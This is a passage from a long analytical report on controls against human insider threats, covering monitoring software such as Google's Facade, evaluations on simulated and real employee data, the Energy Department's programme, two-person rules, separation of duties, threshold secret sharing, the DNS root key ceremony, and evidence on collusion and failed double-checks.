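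Written commitments also address gradual adjustment, because they set a standard before the job has had time to change the person making them. Colleagues who have changed along with their leader can still read what the leader once promised. The leader may have good reasons to break an old promise, and sometimes should, but should have to explain the change openly to someone who can refuse it.

Neither method seems to have been properly tested on people with access to secrets or on heads of powerful organisations. A first trial could measure how much ordinary staff's answers vary when nothing important has changed, and test whether people can deliberately hide a change. It could not easily show whether the answers predict betrayal, because betrayals are rare.

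The results would also need protection against political misuse. An organisation could limit the cases to the use of power in the job, and let the person see the results and respond to them. If the person is a principal, such as a chief executive, someone else would have to keep the original answers, because a principal who controlled the file could rewrite it.

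## Software that watches trusted staff for signs of betrayal

Record checks on cleared staff rely on courts, banks and border officials, but an employer can also log what people do on its computers and use software to look for signs of theft or sabotage. In 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst leaked classified information, the US president ordered federal agencies to set up programmes against insider threats. Monitoring activity on classified networks became a minimum requirement for these programmes. Nuclear companies that hold classified information must also monitor any classified computer system, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*.

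### From activity logs to an investigation

The software collects logs of what each person does, such as opening files, sending email, printing and visiting websites. Some systems also use personnel data, such as the person's job and manager, or the text of messages. A model learns what is normal for that person, for people in similar jobs, or for both. It then scores each new action, or each day's activity, by how unusual it is. An analyst investigates the activity with the highest scores and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a new project.

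Anomaly detection needs no examples of betrayal. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), for example, describes a model trained only on normal behaviour so that it can flag anything unfamiliar.

Google has used a more elaborate version since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Whenever someone opens a document, queries a database or uses an internal website, the system compares that person's context, mainly whom they meet, whose code they review and who shares their manager, with the set of people who have used the same resource before. If the two groups have little in common, the score is high.

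In theory, the model ranks events by a ratio called lift:

lift = (probability of this action for someone in this context) / (probability of this action for anyone)

Suppose one in 10,000 accesses across a company is to a folder of chip designs. Among hardware engineers the share is one in 100, so the lift, which is the group's share divided by the company-wide share, is 100. Among advertising staff the share is one in a million, so the lift is 0.01. The folder is rarely used across the company, but only a visit by the advertising staff is suspicious.

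Google had too few real attacks to train the model on, so its engineers made artificial ones by pairing one employee's action with another employee's context. The model learned to tell these mismatched pairs from correctly matched ones.

Facade also discards an unusual event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. This removes many false alarms, because a shared project is the usual explanation. But a team that broke the rules together could also escape notice.

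### Classifiers, language models and decoys

A supervised classifier learns from examples that someone has labelled as harmless or malicious. This works well when new cases resemble old ones. Kantchelian and colleagues rejected the approach because they expected the next insider to have different targets and methods from the last.

Language models can read messages and connect events that a simple count would miss. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests them on an invented company. To solve some of its cases, a model must link the actions of several people, follow a trail over several days or notice that an expected event never happened.

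Language models can also judge the tone of a text. In *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025), a model and human readers disagreed widely about the sentiment of only five of 385 reviews of the kind people post on job sites. But someone who writes an angry review may not intend to harm the company, so judging tone accurately does little to identify the people who do.

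Microsoft reports in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) that customers graded 1,088 alerts from its language-model detector and judged 80.1% of them correct. The detector looks for cyberattacks in general, many of which leave clearer traces than an employee who misuses legitimate access, so its precision against insiders could be much lower.

An organisation can also plant decoys called honeypots, such as fake confidential files that nobody has a good reason to open. Someone might still open one by mistake, so the organisation has to decide how much evidence it needs before it acts. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) treats this as a mathematical problem. The evidence threshold that minimises total harm depends on how the harm from a malicious insider compares with the harm of accusing an innocent one.

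### Why high scores on simulated companies mean little

Employers rarely release records of what their staff do, so most researchers test detectors on data from invented companies. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT datasets are the most widely used. One popular version, r4.2, covers 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million activities, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal activities for 70 of the employees.

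The simulated company in r4.2 has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 staff, a higher share than in real companies. A detector that catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 56 insiders and about nine harmless people there, so 86% of the people it flagged would be insiders. In a real organisation with one insider among 10,000 staff, fewer than 1% of those flagged would be insiders. Misconduct makes up a much smaller share of activities than insiders do of staff, at about 0.02% in r4.2. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested language models on artificial logs in which 1% of entries were insider threats, about 45 times the share in r4.2.

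A detector could also learn patterns that exist only because the simulation's designers put them there. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2013 paper by two of the designers, Glasser and Lindauer, describes a scenario in which an employee loses colleagues to layoffs, becomes dissatisfied, arrives less punctually and uploads company documents to Dropbox. A detector could learn to treat lateness as a warning sign because the designers had linked it to dissatisfaction. The simulated employees also have personality scores, so a detector could "discover" a connection between personality and misconduct in the same way.

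Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they had no comparable real data, so they chose most of their settings ad hoc, and their synthetic data was much "cleaner" than the real data the programme later used. They say synthetic data can be used to test whether a detector finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether heavy users are more likely to be malicious.

Researchers sometimes forget these warnings. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) wrongly describes CERT as data from a real enterprise. Its method cut false positives on r4.2 from about 80 a day to 6.3. But the same rate per person in an organisation of 5,000 would produce about 11,500 false positives a year, and real staff are less predictable than simulated ones. Another method in the same comparison produced 0.42 false positives a day but detected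 almost nobody.

Newer simulations, such as *Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), are harder for detectors. In *Chimera*, language models played the staff of a 20-person organisation, and some of them carried out attacks while continuing their ordinary work. Existing detectors did substantially worse on this data than on older datasets. They also did much worse when conditions changed between training and testing, and conditions change whenever a real company reorganises or replaces its software. Attacks are unrealistically common in *Chimera* too, where they produce about a fifth of the log entries.

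### Tests among real employees

In the 2010s DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a more realistic test. Goldberg, Young and colleagues describe it in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*. They used 16 months of computer records from about 5,500 real people in an unnamed organisation. Each person generated about 1,000 events per working day. A separate team invented 28 kinds of betrayal and inserted 54 instances into the records without telling the researchers what to look for.

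The researchers combined the scores of many detectors. Each month they measured the probability that the combined score would rank a randomly chosen day with inserted misconduct above a randomly chosen ordinary day. The result ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 and averaged 0.85. On the same scale, the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 for polygraphs in its laboratory data.

The organisation produced about 150,000 person-days of activity each month, so even with an average of 0.85, a typical inserted day would have had roughly 22,000 ordinary days ranked above it. But an analyst needs only one good lead to uncover a case. In October 2012 the inserted cases included two conspiracies of three people each, and the best detector ranked a day from one conspiracy 13th and a day from the other 17th. The researchers identified that detector as the best only afterwards, so an analyst would not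 have known which ranking to trust.

Detectors designed for particular offences, such as sabotage or theft of intellectual property, generally did worse than the combined score. This supports Google's decision not to rely on known patterns. The researchers could not measure the true rate of false alarms, because nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 real people were also doing something wrong.

When Google tested Facade on its own staff, 15 employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, and some of them sought unpublished AI research and model weights. If analysts had investigated the ten people Facade ranked highest each day, they would have reached three or four of the 15. That is a good result for a company with more than 100,000 employees, but it would still have missed at least 11 of them. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would recognise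 an attacker whenever they investigated one.

The test suited Facade because the volunteers looked outside their own work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect an employee who misuses files relevant to their job. This gap is serious because most of the insiders whom Camp and Williams studied used their everyday access. An engineer who works on model weights every day could copy them without opening any unfamiliar files.

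Facade is also poorly suited to detecting gradual change. A person's score for using a resource falls as they use it more often, and the system updates its information about each person's colleagues daily. Someone who slowly takes on more access can therefore look normal, as with the yearly baseline. Misconduct that is already common can look normal too. When the researchers added 256 copies of the attacks to the training data as if they were legitimate, the model did worse than chance.

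### How many false alerts an organisation can handle

The table shows a hypothetical organisation that scores 5,000 people every day and has one real insider a year. In this example, the software flags the insider once, and an analyst needs two hours to check each false alert.

| False-positive rate per person per day | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are correct | Analyst hours a year | Harmless staff flagged at least once a year |
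|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,250 | 0.005% | 36,500 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1,825 | 0.05% | 3,650 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 183 | 0.5% | 365 | 4% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would keep about two analysts busy all year. They would clear about 1,800 false alarms, each covering one person's activity for one day, for every real case, and might well have stopped paying attention by the time the real one arrived. The last column assumes that false alarms fall on people at random, but they would probably fall repeatedly on those with unusual jobs.

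The problem is worse for large companies that score each event separately. Google's best result, a false-positive rate of 0.0003%, applies to the most conspicuous event in its simulated attacks. At that rate, ten billion events a year would leave analysts with about 30,000 false alerts to check. Google found it too expensive to check single events continuously, so its Facade system also combines each person's events and ranks people. An organisation that cannot handle many false alerts has to accept missing most insiders.

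### The Energy Department's programme on paper

Analysts can investigate only the information that reaches them. The Department of Energy set up an insider threat programme in 2014, but more than eight years later it had not met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). The department did not monitor all its classified networks and did not know how many stand-alone ones it had.

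Divided responsibility was part of the problem. The official in charge belonged to the security office, while the centre that analysed cases belonged to counterintelligence and reported to the secretary separately. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2023) found that local working groups did not consistently send the centre information. The programme had no dedicated budget at the contractor-run sites that build and study nuclear weapons.

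Outside reviewers had given the department nearly 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, but it did not formally track its response to them. NASA, which was providing technical help, ended its review in 2021 because the department had made so little progress. At the time of the audit, the programme's most recent annual report covered 2017. It counted about 250 unclassified incidents, most of them unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system.

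The department has since resumed its annual reports, and a revised order in December 2024 put the analysis centre under the programme's senior official. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations and considered the other two partially addressed. It closed four of the five largely because of what the new order requires. That is weaker evidence of progress than a count of monitored networks or resolved cases would be, because the department did not fully carry out its earlier order.

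### Costs to staff and whistleblowers

Monitoring may make staff anxious, less willing to trust their employer and worse at their jobs. If software treats opening an unfamiliar document as suspicious, a careful employee may stop helping other teams or reading about their work, even if the company never accuses anyone.

These effects could also make the software less accurate. If dissatisfied staff become less punctual, as the CERT designers assumed, monitoring that makes people dissatisfied will cause more of the lateness that the software treats as a warning sign.

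European Union data-protection law requires employers to have a lawful basis for collecting personal data and to collect no more than they need. It also restricts the use of software to make serious decisions without human involvement. American federal programmes have their own privacy rules, and two of the seven standards that the Energy Department had not met concerned these rules. The department had no formal system of independent reviews to check that its programme complied with the law, and it gave the staff who ran the programme no formal training in privacy and civil liberties.

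Whistleblowers are especially at risk from this monitoring. Someone who collects evidence of wrongdoing may open unfamiliar files, copy them and contact outsiders, much as a thief would. Two of the scenarios in the DARPA test were named "Manning Up" and "Snowed In", apparently after Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets that they thought the public should know. Software can flag the copying, but a person has to judge the reason for it. If that person works for the executive the documents incriminate, the whistleblower has little protection.

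### Limits on the people who run the system

Whoever controls a monitoring system can learn who is looking for another job, who has complained and who talks to whom. The rules for nuclear companies put a senior company official in control of the system and let the company review its own programme each year. This arrangement may work against a dishonest technician, but a chief executive could use the same system to find critics and then order staff to delete any record of the search.

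A company could make deletion much harder by sending an outside custodian, such as an auditor, a copy of each log entry as the system creates it. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who altered an old record would also have to change every later code. If the company encrypts the copy and a board committee holds the key, the custodian can check that the logs are intact without reading them.

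The organisation can also hide names until there is a good reason to reveal them. The DARPA researchers could still rank suspicious days using anonymised records. An analyst in an ordinary company could work the same way, and would need agreement from a privacy officer with a different boss before opening a named case. A person's job and files may still be enough to identify them. The system should also log the analysts' own searches.

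Google limits what Facade collects, leaving out personal accounts, general web browsing and private meetings. The company also checks that the results do not over-represent certain categories of employees, and explains the method to its staff.

Anomaly detection works badly for executives because they have few peers to compare them with, and their work gives them a reason to look at almost anything. Fixed rules would be more useful. The system could alert the board whenever an executive reads employees' private messages, overrides a safety control or turns off monitoring, however often they have done it before. An executive could still tell someone else to do these things, so the log should record who gave the order as well as who carried it out.

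## How two-person rules and separation of duties work

Monitoring software can usually catch a theft only once it has begun. An organisation can also try to prevent anyone from committing one alone. People often use the term "two-person rule" for any of four different methods of doing this.

| Arrangement | Example | What stops one person | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people present | Work on a nuclear missile | A colleague sees the wrong step and intervenes | The colleague isn't looking or doesn't understand the work |
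| Two people acting together | A missile launch | The equipment needs both of them | Both obey the same bad order |
| A secret divided between people | Recovery of an encryption key | Nobody holds enough of the secret to use it | Enough holders combine their parts |
| A task split into steps | A company payment | Each step needs a different person | The approver signs without checking |

An AI developer that wanted two people to approve any copying of its model weights would have to choose among these methods or combine them.

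### Two people in the room

The US Air Force uses the term "no-lone zone" for a place where nobody may work alone on nuclear weapons. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two people there, both certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. Each must know the task's safety requirements and be able to recognise a wrong step promptly, so someone who knows nothing about missile wiring can't serve as the second person while a technician repairs it. Both must also step in immediately to stop an unauthorised act.

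Team members may briefly lose sight of each other when the work requires it. This violates the rule only if someone alone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component. Teams may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but a war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

Nobody can watch every component all the time, so teams also put seals on equipment. The people who store the seals can't also install them. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), a two-person team inspects the seals on launch equipment at every crew change, or every 24 hours if the crew stays on.

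### Launch keys and launch votes

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how a crew would have launched Minuteman missiles from Delta One, a control centre that is now a historic site. The two officers heard a coded order, checked that it was authentic and took two keys from a locked safe. They read the codes aloud to each other and turned the keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person couldn't turn both. The launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post.

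Minuteman III crews still work in pairs. Wiese writes in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* that a crew casts its vote by turning a key and three switches at the same time. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that both operators must use both hands. A normal launch from the ground requires votes from two crews, so four people must take part.

At least two control centres in a squadron must also be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. After a single vote, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives other crews time to notice the command and cancel it. Although an officer whom Wiese quotes says one crew can't launch by itself, the timer would have little purpose unless a single vote could take effect when it ran out. The protection therefore seems to depend partly on another crew being able to object. Such a veto is weaker than a requirement for consent, because it fails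 if nobody is left to use it.

A disloyal or mistaken crew could also try to block a lawful launch. Wiese explains that several centres can override one that tries to block a launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles if all the ground crews are compromised.

One crew member may sleep on duty, but both must stay awake when the safe that holds the authentication codes is unlocked, when the blast door isn't secure or when a visitor is in the room. The safety rules make an exception for certain senior commanders who visit alone, if they are certified and have not seen the unlock codes or studies of how an unauthorised launch might happen.

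If only one centre can still monitor and block a squadron's missiles, its crew normally removes the launch codes and keeps only the code that blocks a launch. In some emergencies the Air Force can instead put two crews in that centre, and both must authenticate the order. This still involves four people, but they can more easily persuade or threaten each other when they are in one room.

Launch crews judge whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise, and no one else has to approve the president's decision to launch. The procedure is therefore a strong check on operators but almost no check on a principal whose judgement has changed.

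### Payments and the Clark-Wilson model

Separation of duties divides a task into steps that different people must carry out. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the example of a company payment. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and a second clerk issues the cheque. All three would have to collude to commit fraud.

Under a static version of the rule, one clerk always prepares vouchers and another always issues cheques. Under a dynamic version, a clerk can do either job but not both for the same payment. The dynamic version makes it easier to cover lunch breaks and holidays. Sandhu proposed that each electronic voucher carry a list of who had completed each step, so that the computer could stop the clerk who prepared it from issuing the cheque.

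One of Sandhu's conveniences would weaken this protection. If a supervisor prepared a voucher because no clerk was available, a clerk could later take formal responsibility for preparing it without re-entering the data, and the supervisor could then approve it. The record would show that two people took part, but the supervisor would have both prepared and approved the voucher.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney developed the best-known formal version of these ideas. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* says they presented it in April 1987. They argued that computer security research had concentrated on secrecy, the military's main concern, and had neglected data integrity, which mattered more to business. An attacker who alters a company's accounts can do great damage without reading anything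 confidential.

Their model has three parts. First, users can change important data only through approved procedures, called well-formed transactions, which take the data from one correct state to another. A bank transfer, for example, must debit one account and credit another by the same amount, so a clerk can't just type in a new balance. Second, separation of duties prevents one person from carrying out a whole sensitive task. Third, an audit trail records what people did.

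Designs other than Clark and Wilson's model can also work. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions and separated duties but didn't meet the model's rules.

### How to divide a secret

Cutting a secret into pieces is a poor way to share it. If a company gives two people half of a 12-digit code each, either one has to guess only the other six digits, which leaves a million possibilities instead of a trillion. If one person loses their half, the company may lose the code.

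Threshold secret sharing solves both problems. It divides a secret into n shares so that any m of them can reconstruct it, but fewer than m reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola and, in general, m points determine a polynomial of degree m − 1.

To share a secret number s, a computer chooses random numbers a₁ to aₘ₋₁ and forms the polynomial:

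f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹

It then gives f(1) to the first person, f(2) to the second and so on. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number larger than both s and n.

Suppose the secret is 7, the prime is 11 and any two of three people can recover the secret. If the random number is 5, then f(x) = 7 + 5x. The values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22, and each person's share is the remainder after division by 11, which gives 1, 6 and 0. The first two people see that the line rises by 5 from one share to the next. They subtract 5 from the first share to go back to x = 0 and get −4, which is equivalent to 7 because −4 + 11 = 7. The first person alone knows only that the line passes through 1 at x = 1, and for each of the 11 possible secrets there is exactly one such line.

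Once people have combined their shares, however, the whole secret exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer could copy it. Physical security and trustworthy staff therefore still matter.

### The key at the root of the internet's naming system

The domain name system translates internet names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers, and the chain of signatures begins with a single key for the root of the system. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which carries out the IANA functions, operates this key under a contract from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

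The company Verisign signs the root's records with a separate key. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends IANA a request for each quarter, and staff use the root key to sign it at a formal ceremony. The root key stays inside tamper-resistant hardware, in a locked safe in a locked room.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate the hardware, with their credentials inserted one at a time. At least three officers must stay while it is active. The officers come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The policy publishes the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so the protection comes from control of the cards.

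A different group can help recover the key after a disaster. Its members hold shares of a master key that protects the backups, and any five of the seven shares can rebuild it. No person or organisation may hold the whole master key. Five disloyal members could not recover the key by themselves, because they would also need a backup from the safes.

| Role | What the person does or controls |
|---|---|
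| Crypto officer | Has a key to a deposit box that holds an activation credential |
| Recovery key shareholder | Keeps a share of the master key and proves it every year |
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the ceremony but can't enter the inner rooms alone |
| Internal witness | Accompanies the administrator into those rooms |
| Safe security controller | Knows the safe combinations |
| Physical access control manager | Approves entry |
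| Operations security staff | Keep the blank access cards |
| System administrator | Activates the access cards |

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) sets out the duties of the administrator, witness and safe controllers, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) separates approval of entry from control of the cards. Under the 2022 edition of the key management procedure, each deposit box opens only with both a guard key and the officer's own key. If nobody fills two roles, a ceremony needs at least six people: three officers, an administrator, a witness and a safe controller.

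The system combines all four arrangements. An earlier plan, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have gone further by splitting the root key itself among several organisations. Under the present system, one operator has the complete key in its hardware, and outsiders control its activation.

The operator also replaces the key from time to time. Deployment of the newest key was due to finish in October 2026, according to Wessels and Arends in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. A new key can't enter service until every site has received its copies, and the operator must treat the key as compromised if it loses track of any copy in transit.

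### Why shared authority still needs vetting

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that multi-person control depends on sound personnel security. IANA checks the criminal record, references and finances of everyone in a trusted role, including the outside officers, at least every five years, as far as national laws allow. It normally considers rejecting anyone with a conviction for computer crime, however old, or a fraud judgment in the past five years. Like the automatic checks on people with security clearances, these would reveal little about a slow change in someone's values.

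Suppose each of two people would betray the organisation with probability p. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both would do so is p², which is one in 10,000 when p is 1%.

Their decisions may be linked, though. Give each person a score of 1 if they would betray and 0 if they would not. The average score is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The chance that both would betray is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. If r is the correlation between the scores, the covariance is r × p(1 − p), so:

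chance that both would betray = p² + r × p(1 − p)

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both would betray, if p = 1% | Compared with independent people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 51 times |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times |

If each person has a 1% chance of betrayal, a correlation of 0.1 means that when one would betray, the chance that the other would too is about 11% instead of 1%. Better vetting that halved each person's chance to 0.5% would cut the risk of both betraying by about half, or by three-quarters if the two people were independent.

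Two people's decisions can be linked because they are friends, answer to the same boss or passed the same weak background check. The link could be particularly strong if colleagues' values drift together. IANA uses officers from separate organisations, which should weaken such links. Missile crews in the same squadron share training and commanders, so a second crew probably adds less independence than a second organisation would.

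The formula also assumes that a wrongdoer needs a willing partner. If the second person only watches, the wrongdoer can succeed because the watcher makes a mistake. Suppose a technician has a 1% chance of betraying and a colleague would miss one wrongful act in five. The technician then has a 0.2% chance of betraying and succeeding, which is 20 times the chance that two independent people would both betray. The chance is higher still if the colleague defers to the technician's rank.

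### What each extra signature costs

Each additional person who must agree can also block a legitimate act by being ill, unreachable or stubborn. The table assumes that each person would betray with 1% probability and is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others.

| People needed | Chance that enough would betray | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
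| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 19% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1 million | 27% |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 480 million | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 52% |

On these assumptions, requiring any three of seven people is both safer and more dependable than requiring two particular people. Spare members also make it harder for one person to sabotage the work by refusing, because five of the seven would have to refuse to stop it, whereas either member of a pair could stop it alone. But the organisation has to find, vet and replace seven trustworthy people instead of two.

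A single event can also keep several people away at once. In April 2020, early in the covid pandemic, IANA changed its policy to allow extra signatures to be made in advance, for use when it may be unable to hold later ceremonies.

Companies routinely face a milder version of this problem. An account may have hundreds of debits and credits, and Sandhu notes that requiring a different person for each would paralyse an organisation with only a few dozen clerks. He also warns that staff will look for ways around controls that stop them from doing their jobs.

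IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) includes official ways to bypass the controls. If too few crypto officers can attend, the operator can postpone the ceremony or ask officers to send their deposit-box keys. If there is no time to postpone and the keys are not available, staff can drill open the boxes, but they must film the drilling and sign statements about it. The officers' locks therefore protect better against secret use of the root key than against an operator that openly decides to use it.

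## Collusion, coercion and rank: how two-person rules fail

A two-person rule protects an organisation only if the second person might refuse when the first would not. The two people can agree to break the rule together, or the second can stop paying attention. An outsider can threaten both, or both can obey the same superior. Each of these makes their decisions less independent, and by the formula in the previous section, even a modest correlation removes much of the protection.

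### Lying together for money

Weisel and Shalvi's *Corrupt Collaboration* tested how working with a partner affects honesty. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw that number, rolled another die in private and reported a second number. Each player earned that many euros if the numbers matched and nothing if they differed. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the dice.

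Honest players would match in one round out of six, or 16.7%. The 20 pairs reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. When 36 other people each played both roles alone, they reported matches in 54.9%. People lied often when alone, and more often with a partner who shared the profit.

When the researchers then paid B a flat €1, matches fell to about 42%. Giving A flat pay instead had nearly the same effect, even though B alone decided whether the numbers matched.

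B also seemed to take cues from A. In the original version, five A players reported a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners reported 20 matches. Only five of the other 15 B players did so. Across the pairs, the correlation between these most blatant forms of lying was about 0.58. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* says friendship is an unlikely explanation because the players could not see each other, and mentions that another team's replication found a similar but smaller effect.

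The stakes were only a few euros, and player B had no duty to stop player A. The experiment is therefore better evidence about partners who share a reward than about inspectors.

Bribery experiments are closer to a two-person rule. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that the "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to decide together, increased corrupt behaviour in a standard laboratory game. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the principle to the people offering bribes instead of the officials receiving them. The principle made no difference in one-off games but reduced bribes in repeated ones. These results are too few and too mixed to show that a second official makes bribery harder.

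### Frauds with several perpetrators

Fraud often involves more than one person. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
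| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. But some large frauds may need more people, and a company may be more likely to hire an examiner when it suspects a large conspiracy.

A high share of frauds involving collusion could be a sign that controls work, because a rule that stopped every lone thief would leave only frauds that involve collusion. The table therefore doesn't show that two-person rules fail half the time. To measure a rule's effect, researchers would need to know how many frauds it prevented.

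Collusion among insiders is also a risk at guarded sites. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. In 1998 a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a conspiracy of several insiders as a highly credible threat.

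### Shared test answers at Malmstrom

The missile officers who cheated together on proficiency tests worked at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Four officers were at the centre of a ring that shared answers by phone, according to a Defense Department (2014) briefing. The cheating may have lasted from November 2011 to November 2013. Investigators found it by chance when they searched officers' phones during a drug inquiry.

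The investigation eventually implicated 100 officers but did not substantiate the allegations against nine. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives details for 79. Of these, 71 sent or received test material, three asked for it but did not get it, and five knew about the cheating but did not report it.

The pass mark was 90%, and the general in charge said none of the officers needed help to reach it. They wanted perfect scores because commanders used the results to decide promotions. Investigators also concluded that commanders had tacitly condoned rule-bending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The officers therefore shared a motive to cheat and a reason to expect that nobody would object.

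This shows that people who have passed the same vetting and work under the same pressure can keep one another's secrets for a long time, though it doesn't show that those involved would have helped each other launch a missile without authority.

One remedy is to pair people at random and at short notice. Malmstrom had about 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). Random pairing would have put two of the four ringleaders together about once in 3,000 draws, but it would have paired two of the 79 officers about once in six. Random pairing therefore works well against a small ring but badly against a habit that much of the unit shares.

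An organisation can also ensure that the second person gains nothing from the act. For instance, an AI developer could bar anyone whose bonus depends on a product's launch date from approving copies of its model weights. In the dice game, paying one partner a flat amount sharply reduced lying, but matches were still more than twice as common as they would have been with honest play.

Signatories from outside the organisation are less likely to share its habits, although they can be corrupted too. In the ACFE survey, the median loss was $200,000 when fraudsters colluded with other employees, $240,000 with suppliers and $372,000 with customers. The suppliers and customers could profit from the fraud through their business with the company, so an outside signatory should have no other dealings with the organisation.

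### Double-checks in hospitals

Two honest people can also fail if one of them relies on the other. Children's hospitals commonly ask two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at one children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors.

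The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently double-checked only 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, one nurse first shared information that could influence the other, as when someone reads out an answer and asks a colleague to confirm it. Nurses skipped or did not finish the remaining checks.

The required checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses chose to make an optional check, the odds were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention to checks they chose, or the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence itself prevents errors.

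Other research leaves the same gap. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies, only three of them randomised. Most comparative studies did not establish whether the checks were independent, according to an evidence summary in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

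Nurses have practical reasons to cut checks short. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. At the hospital Westbrook and colleagues studied, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

### Nuclear warheads on the wrong flight

In August 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The aircraft was supposed to carry missiles with dummy warheads to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. It stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale, where ground staff noticed the warheads about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage.

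Several groups should have caught the mistake before take-off, including the staff who took the missiles out of storage, those who moved them to the aircraft and the flight crew. The missiles hung under both wings, but before the flight a navigator checked only the side with the dummy warheads.

A chain of checks like this can look much safer than it is. Suppose five people each miss one mistake in ten. If they work independently, all five will miss the same mistake once in 100,000 times. But if the last four assume someone has already checked, and so each miss nine mistakes in ten, the mistake gets through about once in 15 times.

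### Why more guards may each do less

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied a similar argument to nuclear guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in 2004. After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire. A larger force is more likely to include someone working with attackers. Each guard may also do less because others are on duty, a problem he called social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

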